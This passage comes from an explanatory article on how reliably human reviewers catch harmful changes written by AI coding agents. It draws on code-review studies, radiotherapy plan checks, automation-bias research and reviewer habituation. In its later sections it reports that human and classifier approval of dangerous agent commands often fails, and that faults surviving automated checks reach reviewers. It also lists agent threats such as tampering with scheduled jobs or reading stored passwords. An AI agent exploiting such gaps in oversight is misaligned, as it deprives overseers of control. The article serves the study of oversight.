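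The gain would probably be smaller in daily work. When researchers say they are interested in security, they also hint that there is something to find. The same sentence at the top of every pull request gives no such hint, and reviewers may soon stop reading it. The published results don't include a count of false alarms, so the request may have made reviewers more likely to object as well as better at spotting problems. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 did not finish it, and those who did were probably more motivated.

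The researchers detected no additional benefit from the checklists, even the short one, whose items all applied to the change. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as that of the request itself. Some participants ignored the checklist or read it only after they had finished the review. Others lacked the knowledge to answer it, including one who had thought about MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, concludes that checklists help with complex reviews and may hurt performance in simple ones. For the backup alarm, a checklist could remind the reviewer to ask how often the backup runs, but the reviewer would still have to find out.

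Longer reviews were more likely to catch the password in the log, and interrupted ones were less likely to. Neither factor made a clear difference for MD5, perhaps because catching it depends on already knowing that MD5 is unsafe. One participant who missed the MD5 problem explained, "I was expecting that this could be configured in another part of the software." This assumption matters even more for configuration, since infrastructure code has many settings that other files complete or override. A reviewer who makes it will often be right, so the habit is hard to break.

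No replication of either experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026.

### What reviewers catch at work

Reviewers at work spend much of their attention on things other than errors. In a survey of 873 developers and testers at Microsoft in the early 2010s, finding defects was the most common main reason for reviewing code. Yet in a sample of 570 review comments from the company, 165 suggested tidier or more readable code and 78 pointed out defects. Five of those 78 concerned security, or about 1% of the whole sample. *SeRe* (2026), which presents a collection of security-related reviews, reports that about 1% of review comments also addressed security in Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser.

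Security comments are a poor measure of how well reviewers detect problems, because a reviewer who made none may have had no security problems to find. But the pattern fits what participants told Braz and colleagues. One participant admitted to "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Reviewers at work may also do worse than the experiments suggest. *SeRe* cites research by Yu and colleagues in which reviewers often missed SQL injection, the flaw that 65% of participants caught in the 2021 experiment.

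Other researchers have counted the bugs that got past review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that reviewers approved. *RippleGUItester* (2026) gives a much lower figure for Firefox. Of 97,347 changes merged between May 2019 and January 2025, 11,910 (12.2%) introduced a new bug that someone later traced back to them. The two counts may differ so much because they cover different periods or link bugs to changes in different ways. Neither figure is a detection rate, because calculating one would also require knowing how many faulty changes the reviewers had stopped. The counts would also omit any errors that nobody has noticed yet.

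Field evidence on the size and speed of reviews has similar limits. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared 516 code reviews that had caught a security defect in Chromium OS, Google's operating system for laptops, with 374 that had missed one. Reviews were more likely to miss the defect when the change spanned more directories, and more likely to catch it when they took longer. The first result is a reason to worry about large changes from agents. The second is harder to interpret because catching a defect prolongs a review, since the author has to fix the problem and the reviewer has to look again.

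The study can't establish a limit for the size of a change or the speed of a review. The researchers collected caught and missed defects separately to compare them, so 516 caught out of 890 is not a catch rate. Large pull requests also tend to have other problems, such as mixing unrelated tasks, which, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, makes a critical change easier to miss.

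### Checking radiotherapy plans

Hospitals rely on a similar kind of review. A radiotherapy plan sets where a treatment machine aims its beams and how much radiation it delivers, and a medical physicist checks the plan before the first treatment. A wrong plan is much like a latent error in a configuration, because the machine can deliver a wrong dose without any sign of a fault, and the harm may appear only long afterwards, when an organ fails or a tumour returns. However, checking plans is a recognised part of a physicist's job, with professional guidance on what to look at, whereas a software engineer may review settings between other tasks.

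In *Quality Control Quantification (QCQ)* (2012), Ford and colleagues estimated how many errors this check could detect at best. Staff at two clinics had reported 4,407 incidents, none of which harmed a patient. The researchers took the 292 that could have been most serious, along with a small sample of minor ones, and judged which of 15 common checks could have detected each. The physicist's plan review could have detected 63%, and no other single check reached 50%. A combination of seven checks could have detected 97%.

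Those figures describe opportunities to catch errors, but a physicist can look at a wrong value and miss it. In *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016) counted how many errors physicists caught, using potentially severe near misses that one institution recorded over three years. The plan review could have detected 125 of the errors that went through it, and physicists caught 47 of those (38%). The true rate may be lower, because unnoticed errors would not be in the records, or higher, if staff didn't report errors that a physicist corrected on the spot.

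Planting errors avoids this uncertainty. For *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018) put 17 errors from reports of real incidents into six mock patient charts. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they normally would and caught 67% of the errors (margin of error 58% to 75%). That is well above 38%, perhaps because the physicists knew they were in a study, or because the two sets of errors differed.

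Detection rates varied widely around the average, depending on the error. Physicists caught 92% of the cases in which the planned dose differed from the prescribed one, a check that only requires comparing two numbers. None of them noticed when a plan used the wrong CT scan, although only about six had the chance. They caught an error in the centre point around which the machine rotates 93% of the time when it showed in a reference X-ray image, but only 38% of the time when it was in the planning software. The groups were small, but differences this large suggest that a single detection rate for "plan review" means little unless the reader knows which errors the plans contained.

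### When software writes the plan

Some hospitals now have software that outlines a patient's organs and produces the whole treatment plan. The person who once built the plan step by step now enters a few settings and reviews the result. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) had physicists review 20 prostate cancer plans from an automated system, after deliberately entering wrong settings for five of the patients. Although these were user errors rather than software errors, the physicists' task was much like reviewing an agent's work, since a finished plan could look professional and still be based on a wrong value.

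Some of the wrong values were prescriptions, such as a dose of 66 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) instead of the protocol's 60. Others were safety margins, the few millimetres planners add around the prostate because a patient's organs shift slightly from day to day. Four plans had a margin of 3 mm on every side instead of the protocol's 4 mm at the back and 6 mm everywhere else.

A margin that is too small doesn't look like an error in the finished plan, because the software plans the dose for the smaller area and meets the dose targets there. The shortfall appears only when someone measures the dose over the area the protocol requires. By that measure, the minimum dose to 98% of the prostate target was 56.2 gray, below the required 57 and the typical 59.0.

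Five physicists reviewed the plans. They caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never flagged a correct one, although the paper is inconsistent about whether there were two or three wrong prescriptions. The results for margins were very different. The false-alarm counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Physicist | Wrong margins caught, out of 4 | Correct margins flagged as wrong, out of 16 |
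|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 11 |
| C | 4 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

The physicists caught 60% of the wrong margins on average, but no individual physicist performed close to that average. Two never commented on margins. Physicist A objected to 18 of the 20 plans and was right about 4, so a clinic would learn almost nothing from an objection by A. Only C came close to telling good margins from bad ones, and most of C's objections were wrong too.

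The physicists were diligent. To check a margin, two of them measured a three-dimensional shape by hand with an on-screen ruler, and a third rebuilt the margin in different software, which draws slightly different shapes from the same numbers. They could compare a prescription directly with the protocol, but they had to reconstruct a margin before comparing it with anything. The backup alarm poses a similar but smaller difficulty.

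Court and colleagues also tried two aids. In half of the plans, they put the words "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" into the name of the target area. This made no difference, possibly because nobody expected to find that information in a name. They then added a reference outline with a 5 mm margin, which did not reduce the false alarms. One physicist who had ignored margins started to flag them in this round, after learning that they were at issue. This resembles the effect of asking code reviewers to think about security.

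The study is small, with five physicists from one institution and four wrong margins. The researchers also withheld the form on which the user had entered the settings, because they assumed that busy reviewers often don't look at it. A physicist who read the form would have had a much easier task. The researchers' first suggestion was to make the error less likely by giving each clinic default margins in the software.

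In an earlier study, *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, five radiation therapists checked CT scans containing planted errors before the planning software used them. Four caught every error. The fifth named all the errors aloud and understood the danger, but got distracted and still approved every scan. The researchers scored this therapist at 33%, which brought the average down to 87%. The researchers also asked physicists to approve the outlines of organs. After a software bug forced a restart of that part of the test, only one error remained, a set of missing CT slices, and every physicist missed it.

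The therapist's case shows that a reviewer can notice an error and still approve the change. This review would count as a success in an experiment that measured comments, but as a failure in one that measured approvals. For a safety-relevant configuration, approval is the measure that matters, because it lets the change through.

Radiotherapy researchers tend to be more hopeful about checklists than Braz and colleagues' results justify. *Development and validation of a checklist* cites several studies in which checklists improved error detection, and presents one designed for automatically generated plans. Checklists may help more in this setting because they get reviewers to open parts of the plan they would otherwise skip. Two of Court's physicists skipped the margins, for example, though a checklist would not have helped the other three measure them.

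### The missing experiment on configuration

No published experiment seems to have tested how well people catch harmful settings when they review configuration or infrastructure code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Researchers have instead studied the errors themselves. *Bugs in Infrastructure as Code* (2018) found that many defects in infrastructure code were wrongly assigned values. It recommended code review as a way to catch them but did not test whether reviewers actually catch them. For *A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code* (2025), 22 people sorted known defects into categories, which is much easier than noticing a defect in a change that looks fine.

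Until someone runs that experiment, any detection rate for configuration is a guess based on other tasks. Some features of configuration should make it easier to review than program code. An edit may be a single line, and each setting has a fixed name and a documented meaning. Some dangerous values, such as a firewall rule that admits any address or a permission that applies to every resource, are as recognisable as SQL injection. Reviewers might catch such errors fairly often, at least when they are thinking about security and the change is short. However, the typical change from an agent is not short. The median change that Barrak and colleagues found for undisclosed agents was about twice as long as the changes in Braz and colleagues' two experiments.

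A wrong protective setting is also hard to catch because it passes the automated tests and causes no failure that might alert the reviewer. Its meaning often depends on a file that the change doesn't touch. *Code Review Comprehension* observed ten experienced reviewers during 25 real code reviews and found that they typically build up context before they inspect the code. A reviewer may feel that a one-line edit needs no context. Even a careful reviewer has to hold several pieces of information in mind at once, and *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* reports that working memory affects how well people find defects spread over several places.

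Omissions may be the hardest errors to catch. A diff shows the lines that somebody added or removed, so it doesn't show that a new database lacks a backup or that a new application lacks the setting that would restart it after a freeze. The Optus firewall procedure had an omission of this kind, and none of its three peer reviewers stopped the work.

Researchers could build a useful experiment from the backup alarm example by showing every reviewer the same edit, from 0 to 10, and varying only the schedule in the other file. The edit would be sensible under one schedule and would disable the alarm under the other. Reviewers who read only the diff couldn't tell which case they had, so on average they would flag the sensible edit as often as the harmful one. Only reviewers who opened the schedule could do better, and the researchers could record how many opened it and how long they took.

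## Do people review a change differently when an AI wrote it?

A reviewer who knows that an AI agent wrote a change could trust it too much and accept something they would have questioned from a colleague. They could also be too suspicious and refuse or delay a sound change because an AI produced it. Over-trust is usually the greater danger to a safeguard, but suspicion can also do harm, for example by blocking a change that would repair a broken alarm.

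Concern about over-trust comes mostly from research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or its lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. This bias leads to commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

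A reviewer could make either error with the backup alarm. If the agent writes that the new threshold will stop the false pages and still catch real failures, a reviewer who approves the change on that basis, even though the nightly schedule is available in another file, makes a commission error. If the agent writes nothing and all the tests pass, a reviewer who assumes that one of the tools would have flagged a dead alarm makes an omission error.

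### Missed events in a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes it in detail. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had a monitoring aid, which announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the other instruments were always right.

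The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although each one conflicted with the map or gauges.

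The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But a similar trade-off could be bad in configuration, where a team may gain a little from each of a hundred correct edits and then lose its database because one wrong edit disabled an alarm.

On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, which doesn't fit the explanation that they thought too highly of it. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe such errors, and that the usual responses, training and new procedures, don't address all the causes. Another cause is divided attention. In a review of the field, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and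 the manual ones compete for their attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. An engineer who fits reviews in between other work may be in a similar position.

Professional pilots also acted on false prompts. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots in one set of simulated flights shut down an engine after a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of an engine fire. Afterwards, the pilots said the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

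Skitka's report also describes an attempt to reduce these errors among 144 students. Explaining the two kinds of error lowered the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. Telling them they must verify every instruction and displaying the word "Verify" with each one made no clear difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors. If this carries over to software, a banner telling reviewers to check AI-written changes carefully will achieve little. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, the request to look for security problems may have worked better because it specified what to look for.

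### Doctors with faulty advice

The simulator's aid gave short prompts, whereas a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and coding agents, can give arguments for its answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan, run in the summer of 2025, that tested how doctors handle such advice when it is wrong. The 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the doctors got unmodified recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases.

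Doctors offered sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered partly faulty advice scored 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. Each faulty recommendation probably lowered performance more than these averages suggest, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some may never have seen the errors.

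The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. It does show that even trained professionals who are free to ignore the advice do worse when it is wrong than when it is right.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9). Ratings like these can help only if the other models can recognise the error. In the backup alarm example, three models that had read only the diff would have no more information than the reviewer.

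### Approving a finished draft

The students and doctors were doing the work themselves, with advice available. A doctor could read the case, form an opinion and then look at ChatGPT's suggestion. A pull request reviewer starts from a complete answer and has to find a reason to object. This order probably matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on anchoring, in which people agreed with an AI's decision more often if they saw it before making their own.

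In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, an essay from May 2026, the software engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis argues that an engineer who changes an unfamiliar system by hand has to understand it first, because otherwise the change won't work. When an AI wrote the change and it already passes its tests, nothing similar checks whether the reviewer has understood it. People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In one psychology study, students thought they could explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers much better than they could.

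Reviewers see a finished draft whether a person or an agent wrote the change. But when a colleague wrote it, at least one person has already had to work out how the system behaves, whereas with an agent, possibly nobody has. This difference is smaller for latent errors than Spinellis suggests, because writing a change forces someone to understand it only where a misunderstanding would cause a visible failure. For example, an engineer can raise the alarm's threshold to 10 by hand without knowing how often the backup runs, and everything will appear to work.

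### Are an AI's faults harder to spot?

Spinellis argues that AI-written faults are harder to find than human ones. People make mistakes for many reasons, such as a slip, a forgotten step, a wrong assumption or overload, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the author will probably notice most of these mistakes. But a language model builds its text from likely continuations, so even its faulty code looks right. Spinellis reports no measurements to support this argument.

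No published experiment seems to have compared how often people catch an AI's faults with how often they catch a person's in the same reviewing task. Some related results fit the claim. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a chatbot's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that it was accurate. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure, though they were writing code rather than reviewing it.

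Human mistakes can look plausible too, and about four in five of Braz and colleagues' reviewers missed an unchecked quantity in human-written code. AI-written code can also look odd enough to attract attention. A game developer in an eye-tracking study said that strangely complex code from a person probably had a reason behind it, whereas the same code from an AI "immediately jumps out at me".

The argument is more convincing if it is based on testing rather than on how models choose words. If agents correct whatever automated checks reject, as Hase and colleagues' models mostly did, the faults that reach a reviewer are disproportionately those that the checks can't find. Much of what Spinellis says about style has little bearing on a configuration edit, because a threshold of 10 looks the same whether a person or an AI typed it. The agent's fluency could still matter in the description of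 the edit, where a well-written sentence may persuade the reviewer that somebody has thought about the schedule.

### How people review agents' pull requests

Developers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 65% reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human ones. Forty-four percent said they would block an AI-written change they were still unsure about, and 19% said the same of a human-written one. However, the questionnaire encouraged respondents to compare the two, and, as the pilots showed, people don't always apply the standards they describe.

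The evidence from GitHub records is more mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compares pull requests by AI agents and by people in the same repositories.

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received any review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Of those reviewed: by AI agents only | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Of those reviewed: by both people and AI | 34.3% | 21.9% |
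| Of those reviewed: by people only | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Human review comments that were commands to an agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

Multiplied together, these shares mean that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of all the agents' pull requests and 31% of people's. People were therefore involved almost equally often, but about a quarter of what they wrote on agents' pull requests was instructions to an agent. Such instructions may follow from careful inspection or may just move the work along.

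*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. The difference looks smaller when projects count equally, with an average of 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of people's going through with no human review. The paper also found that the person who reviews an agent's pull request is most often the one who asked for it. This review is independent if the agent counts as the author, but if the agent is a tool, the engineer is checking their own work. With the backup alarm, the engineer seems closer to checking their own work, because they wanted the false pages to stop and would be judging whether their request had succeeded.

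Haider and Zimmermann found that comments on agents' code are most often about correctness, followed by restructuring, documentation and style, but they did not compare them with comments on human-written code. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) studied whether reviewers look past the altered lines, which matters more for catching latent errors. A program searched 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests for the names of existing files or functions outside the change, and found them in 6.5% of the comments. The program missed many such references, and a rough correction for its measured errors raises the share to 9 or 10%.

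Review comments that pointed to other parts of the project were more common in larger repositories, and Farrag found no robust difference in the size of this increase between agents' and people's pull requests. Comments don't capture every check, since a reviewer who opens a related file, such as the backup schedule, and finds nothing wrong usually leaves no comment. Still, the comments give no sign that reviewers make up for an agent's limited knowledge of a project by pointing to the rest of it much more often.

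Refusals are limited evidence of how closely people review changes by AI. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 refused pull requests by agents and could attribute 35.7% to a clear failure by the agent, such as a failed test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were refused for workflow reasons, including duplicates and inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Of 364 merged pull requests, 79.1% had no visible request for revisions and no corrections by a reviewer. This could mean that the changes were good or that nobody reviewed them closely.

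### Why these records can't reveal bias

Suppose a team receives 100 changes from people and 100 from AI agents. Its reviewers reject half of the faulty changes from people and none of the sound ones. The invented numbers below show what could happen with the agents' changes.

| | Faulty changes | Faulty changes refused | Sound changes refused | Total refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's changes | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
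| Agents' changes are worse, and reviewers treat them the same | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Agents' changes are equally good, and reviewers are suspicious | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Agents' changes are worse, and reviewers over-trust them | 20 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A repository records only the total number of refusals. Ten refusals of agents' changes could mean that the agents did worse work or that reviewers were unduly suspicious of them. Five would look like equal treatment, but in the last row reviewers let through 15 faulty changes from agents and only 5 from people. Barrak and colleagues' merge rates have the same problem, even where the comparison is between agents and people in the same repository. To separate bias from quality, a researcher has to know which changes are faulty.

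### Changing only the author label

Experiments avoid the problem by showing people identical code and varying what they are told about its author. The largest is *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomly varied whether the commit message disclosed AI use and whether the code's author was junior or very senior.

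Butler and colleagues found that disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how Microsoft engineers rated code or its author. The engineers did rate the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was attributed to a junior engineer. The result for AI may depend on the workplace, since 97.8% of these engineers used AI to write code. In earlier research at a Chinese technology company, Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent, but the lower ratings came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. Butler and colleagues also did not check whether each Microsoft engineer had noticed the disclosure, so some may have overlooked it.

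Ratings of code don't show whether a reviewer would let a fault through, but an experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues describe, comes closer. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a revision to some code, and varied the complexity and whether the label named a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but greater complexity made developers more likely to accept incorrect revisions. A team that receives long changes from agents therefore has more reason to worry about complexity than about the label.

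People can spend longer reviewing code when it is conspicuously labelled as AI-written. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code written by people. The researchers marked some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool for some participants and left the same passages unmarked for others. Participants generally looked at marked passages for longer, by up to 60% for a complex one. Their eyes moved in steps of about the same length either way, which the researchers interpret as equally thorough reading, although many participants said they had been more thorough with the marked passages. The mark also came with coloured highlighting and the prompt given to the supposed AI, which may explain some of the extra time. The researchers did not measure how many participants found the faults planted in the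 code.

Where researchers did measure performance, knowing the source helped. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang and colleagues gave 28 people AI-written code to check and repair. Those who knew where it came from searched more and did better, but had a higher mental workload. The experiment was small, and repairing code demands more engagement than approving it. An older eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues suggests that extra attention can also go to the wrong place. When a label attributed a change to a machine, reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests. That would not have helped with the backup alarm, because every test passed.

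These experiments give little evidence that an AI label by itself makes software reviewers careless. However, none of them used configuration changes, and all of them made the author's identity visible. At work, reviewers often can't see that an AI wrote a change, because most of the agents that Barrak and colleagues detected had worked under a developer's account, and Tang's participants could not reliably recognise AI-written code on their own. Labelling every AI-written change would solve that, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that reviewers may stop noticing the label once nearly every change carries it.

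Seeing the prompt may help reviewers more than a label that marks the change as AI-written. Fourteen of Khojah's 32 participants used the prompt in their reviews, and seven of them compared the code with what someone had asked the AI to do. For the backup alarm, a reviewer would learn from the prompt that an engineer had asked the agent to stop the false pages. The new threshold does stop them, but the reviewer would also have to check whether it stops real pages.

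## Does scrutiny fall as approvals pile up?

Reviewers may stop noticing the label on AI-written changes, and they may also check the changes themselves less carefully as approvals pile up. An engineer who opens the backup schedule to check an agent's first change of the week may not do so for the fortieth, especially if the previous 39 were fine. This is habituation, a decline in attention to a prompt or task that keeps recurring and is almost always harmless. Habituation is hard to distinguish from justified trust, because a reviewer who has learned that an agent's work is good will also approve more of it.

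Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle approval prompts. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. Just under half said they read the prompts carefully, which is probably an overestimate because it is self-reported. One interviewee felt that checking each request would cancel out the agent's speed, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

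### Seven months of pull requests

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, searched code review records for a similar decline. They ordered the reviews of each of 400 people who had reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents on GitHub in the first seven months of 2025. The 11,429 reviews covered software in general, not configuration specifically.

| | First tenth of a reviewer's experience | Last tenth |
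|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The remaining reviews contained comments but no verdict. A simpler comparison of the earlier and later parts of each person's reviews shows a smaller rise in the approval rate, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less approving.

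Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because of the 22% fall in comments. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have approved more changes but inspected each one as closely as before. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, however closely people read it. The agents received updates during those months, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the code improved.

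There is evidence against some other explanations for the rise. The pull requests didn't get smaller. The approval rate for people's pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Reviewers who dealt with several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, which makes it less likely that improvements to a single agent explain the rise. Habituation to agents would explain these results, but so would the agents improving at about the same time, equally well.

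The study also counts reviews rather than pull requests, so the approval rate can rise because the agent needs fewer corrections. A reviewer who comments twice on a pull request and then approves it has an approval rate of one in three. If the agent needs only one correction next time, the rate is one in two, although the reviewer approved one pull request in each case. Consistent with this, more than half of the rise in approvals was matched by a fall in reviews that contained only comments. The study is good evidence that reviewers behaved differently as they gained experience, but it can't show that they became worse at catching errors.

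### Overload or long exposure?

Workload is a third possibility, since a reviewer with a long queue may skim even if the work still feels new. The median time between when a pull request was opened and when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier reviews to 13.5 in the later ones. Most of that time was probably spent waiting, which suggests that reviewers had longer queues. But Yu and colleagues found no clear link between waiting time and approval.

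Research on medical alerts better separates the effects of overload from those of long exposure. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to more than a million on-screen reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30% less likely to act on a reminder for each extra reminder per visit. Those who received more repeats for the same patient also acted on fewer reminders. But clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to act on reminders, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. However, an earlier study that they cite found that response rates to alerts about recruiting patients to a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

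Ignoring a medical reminder isn't the same as approving a change. But if Ancker and colleagues' results also apply to approvals, the number of prompts that arrive together, and how many are uninformative, may affect scrutiny more than how many months a reviewer has been doing the job.

### One dangerous command per session

To test whether attention falls, researchers need a danger they know about in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such an experiment with the company's own coding agent. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers answer the agent's approval prompts in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied, and nothing dangerous ran if they approved.

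Only 143 testers refused the command (13.6%). Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which an automated classifier allows or blocks each action instead of the person. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers had refused 6 of the 116 it would have let through, so having people review the commands the classifier allowed would have stopped few more of them.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is more direct evidence of falling attention than the GitHub records, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

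Testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts, so fatigue within the session can't explain the early figure. Perhaps they had already formed the habit of clicking "approve" in their everyday work. They may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage, and might have looked harder if their own customer database had been at stake. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment.

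Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default, and it compared people with its own classifier. The classifier is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, but if they were mostly of these kinds, the test suited the classifier. It also doesn't report how many sound commands the testers and the classifier blocked in the experiment.

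The backup alarm edit is reversible and doesn't look dangerous, so neither the 13.6% nor the 89% is a good guide to how often a person or a classifier would catch it. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but noted that auto mode would still have missed 11% of the commands.

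### Refusing plans and approving steps

According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's approval prompts in ordinary use. That proves little by itself, since most of the actions are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which are written outlines of what it intends to do (not Terraform's plan output), compared with 3% of single actions.

Anthropic doesn't report how many of the plans or actions were bad, so the two rates can't show that people judge plans more accurately. Many rejections may just mean the user wanted something else. Still, people who turn down two plans in five are presumably reading them. A plan also appears less often than an action prompt and describes the work as a whole, which is closer to what the user asked for. In the backup example, a plan that mentioned the new threshold would give the engineer a good opportunity to remember how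 often the backup runs, while the edit might arrive as one prompt among dozens.

Some users respond to repeated prompts by turning them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that users had approved the agent's actions in advance in 80 of the 290 incident reports it analysed. That count doesn't measure how much advance approval raises the risk, because many sessions without incident run the same way. But a company that adds prompts may end up with less review than before if more users turn them off.

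### Rare faults are easier to miss

People did much better in a browser game by Alex Wauters, in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (scalex.dev) reports that the average player caught two thirds of the threats, based on about 409,000 decisions in 40,000 plays. However, the game warned players about threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats, whereas an engineer at work may go months without seeing one. The experiment was also uncontrolled, and its players were self-selected.

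The game is more useful for comparing kinds of threat. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer. They missed 23.8% of those that made lasting changes, such as tampering with scheduled jobs, and 35.0% of those that went beyond the agent's proper scope, such as reading stored passwords. Miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end, although by then players may have been rushing because of the time limit.

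Some players who caught the threats also blocked many safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players blocked a routine command for clearing out old build files 45% of the time.

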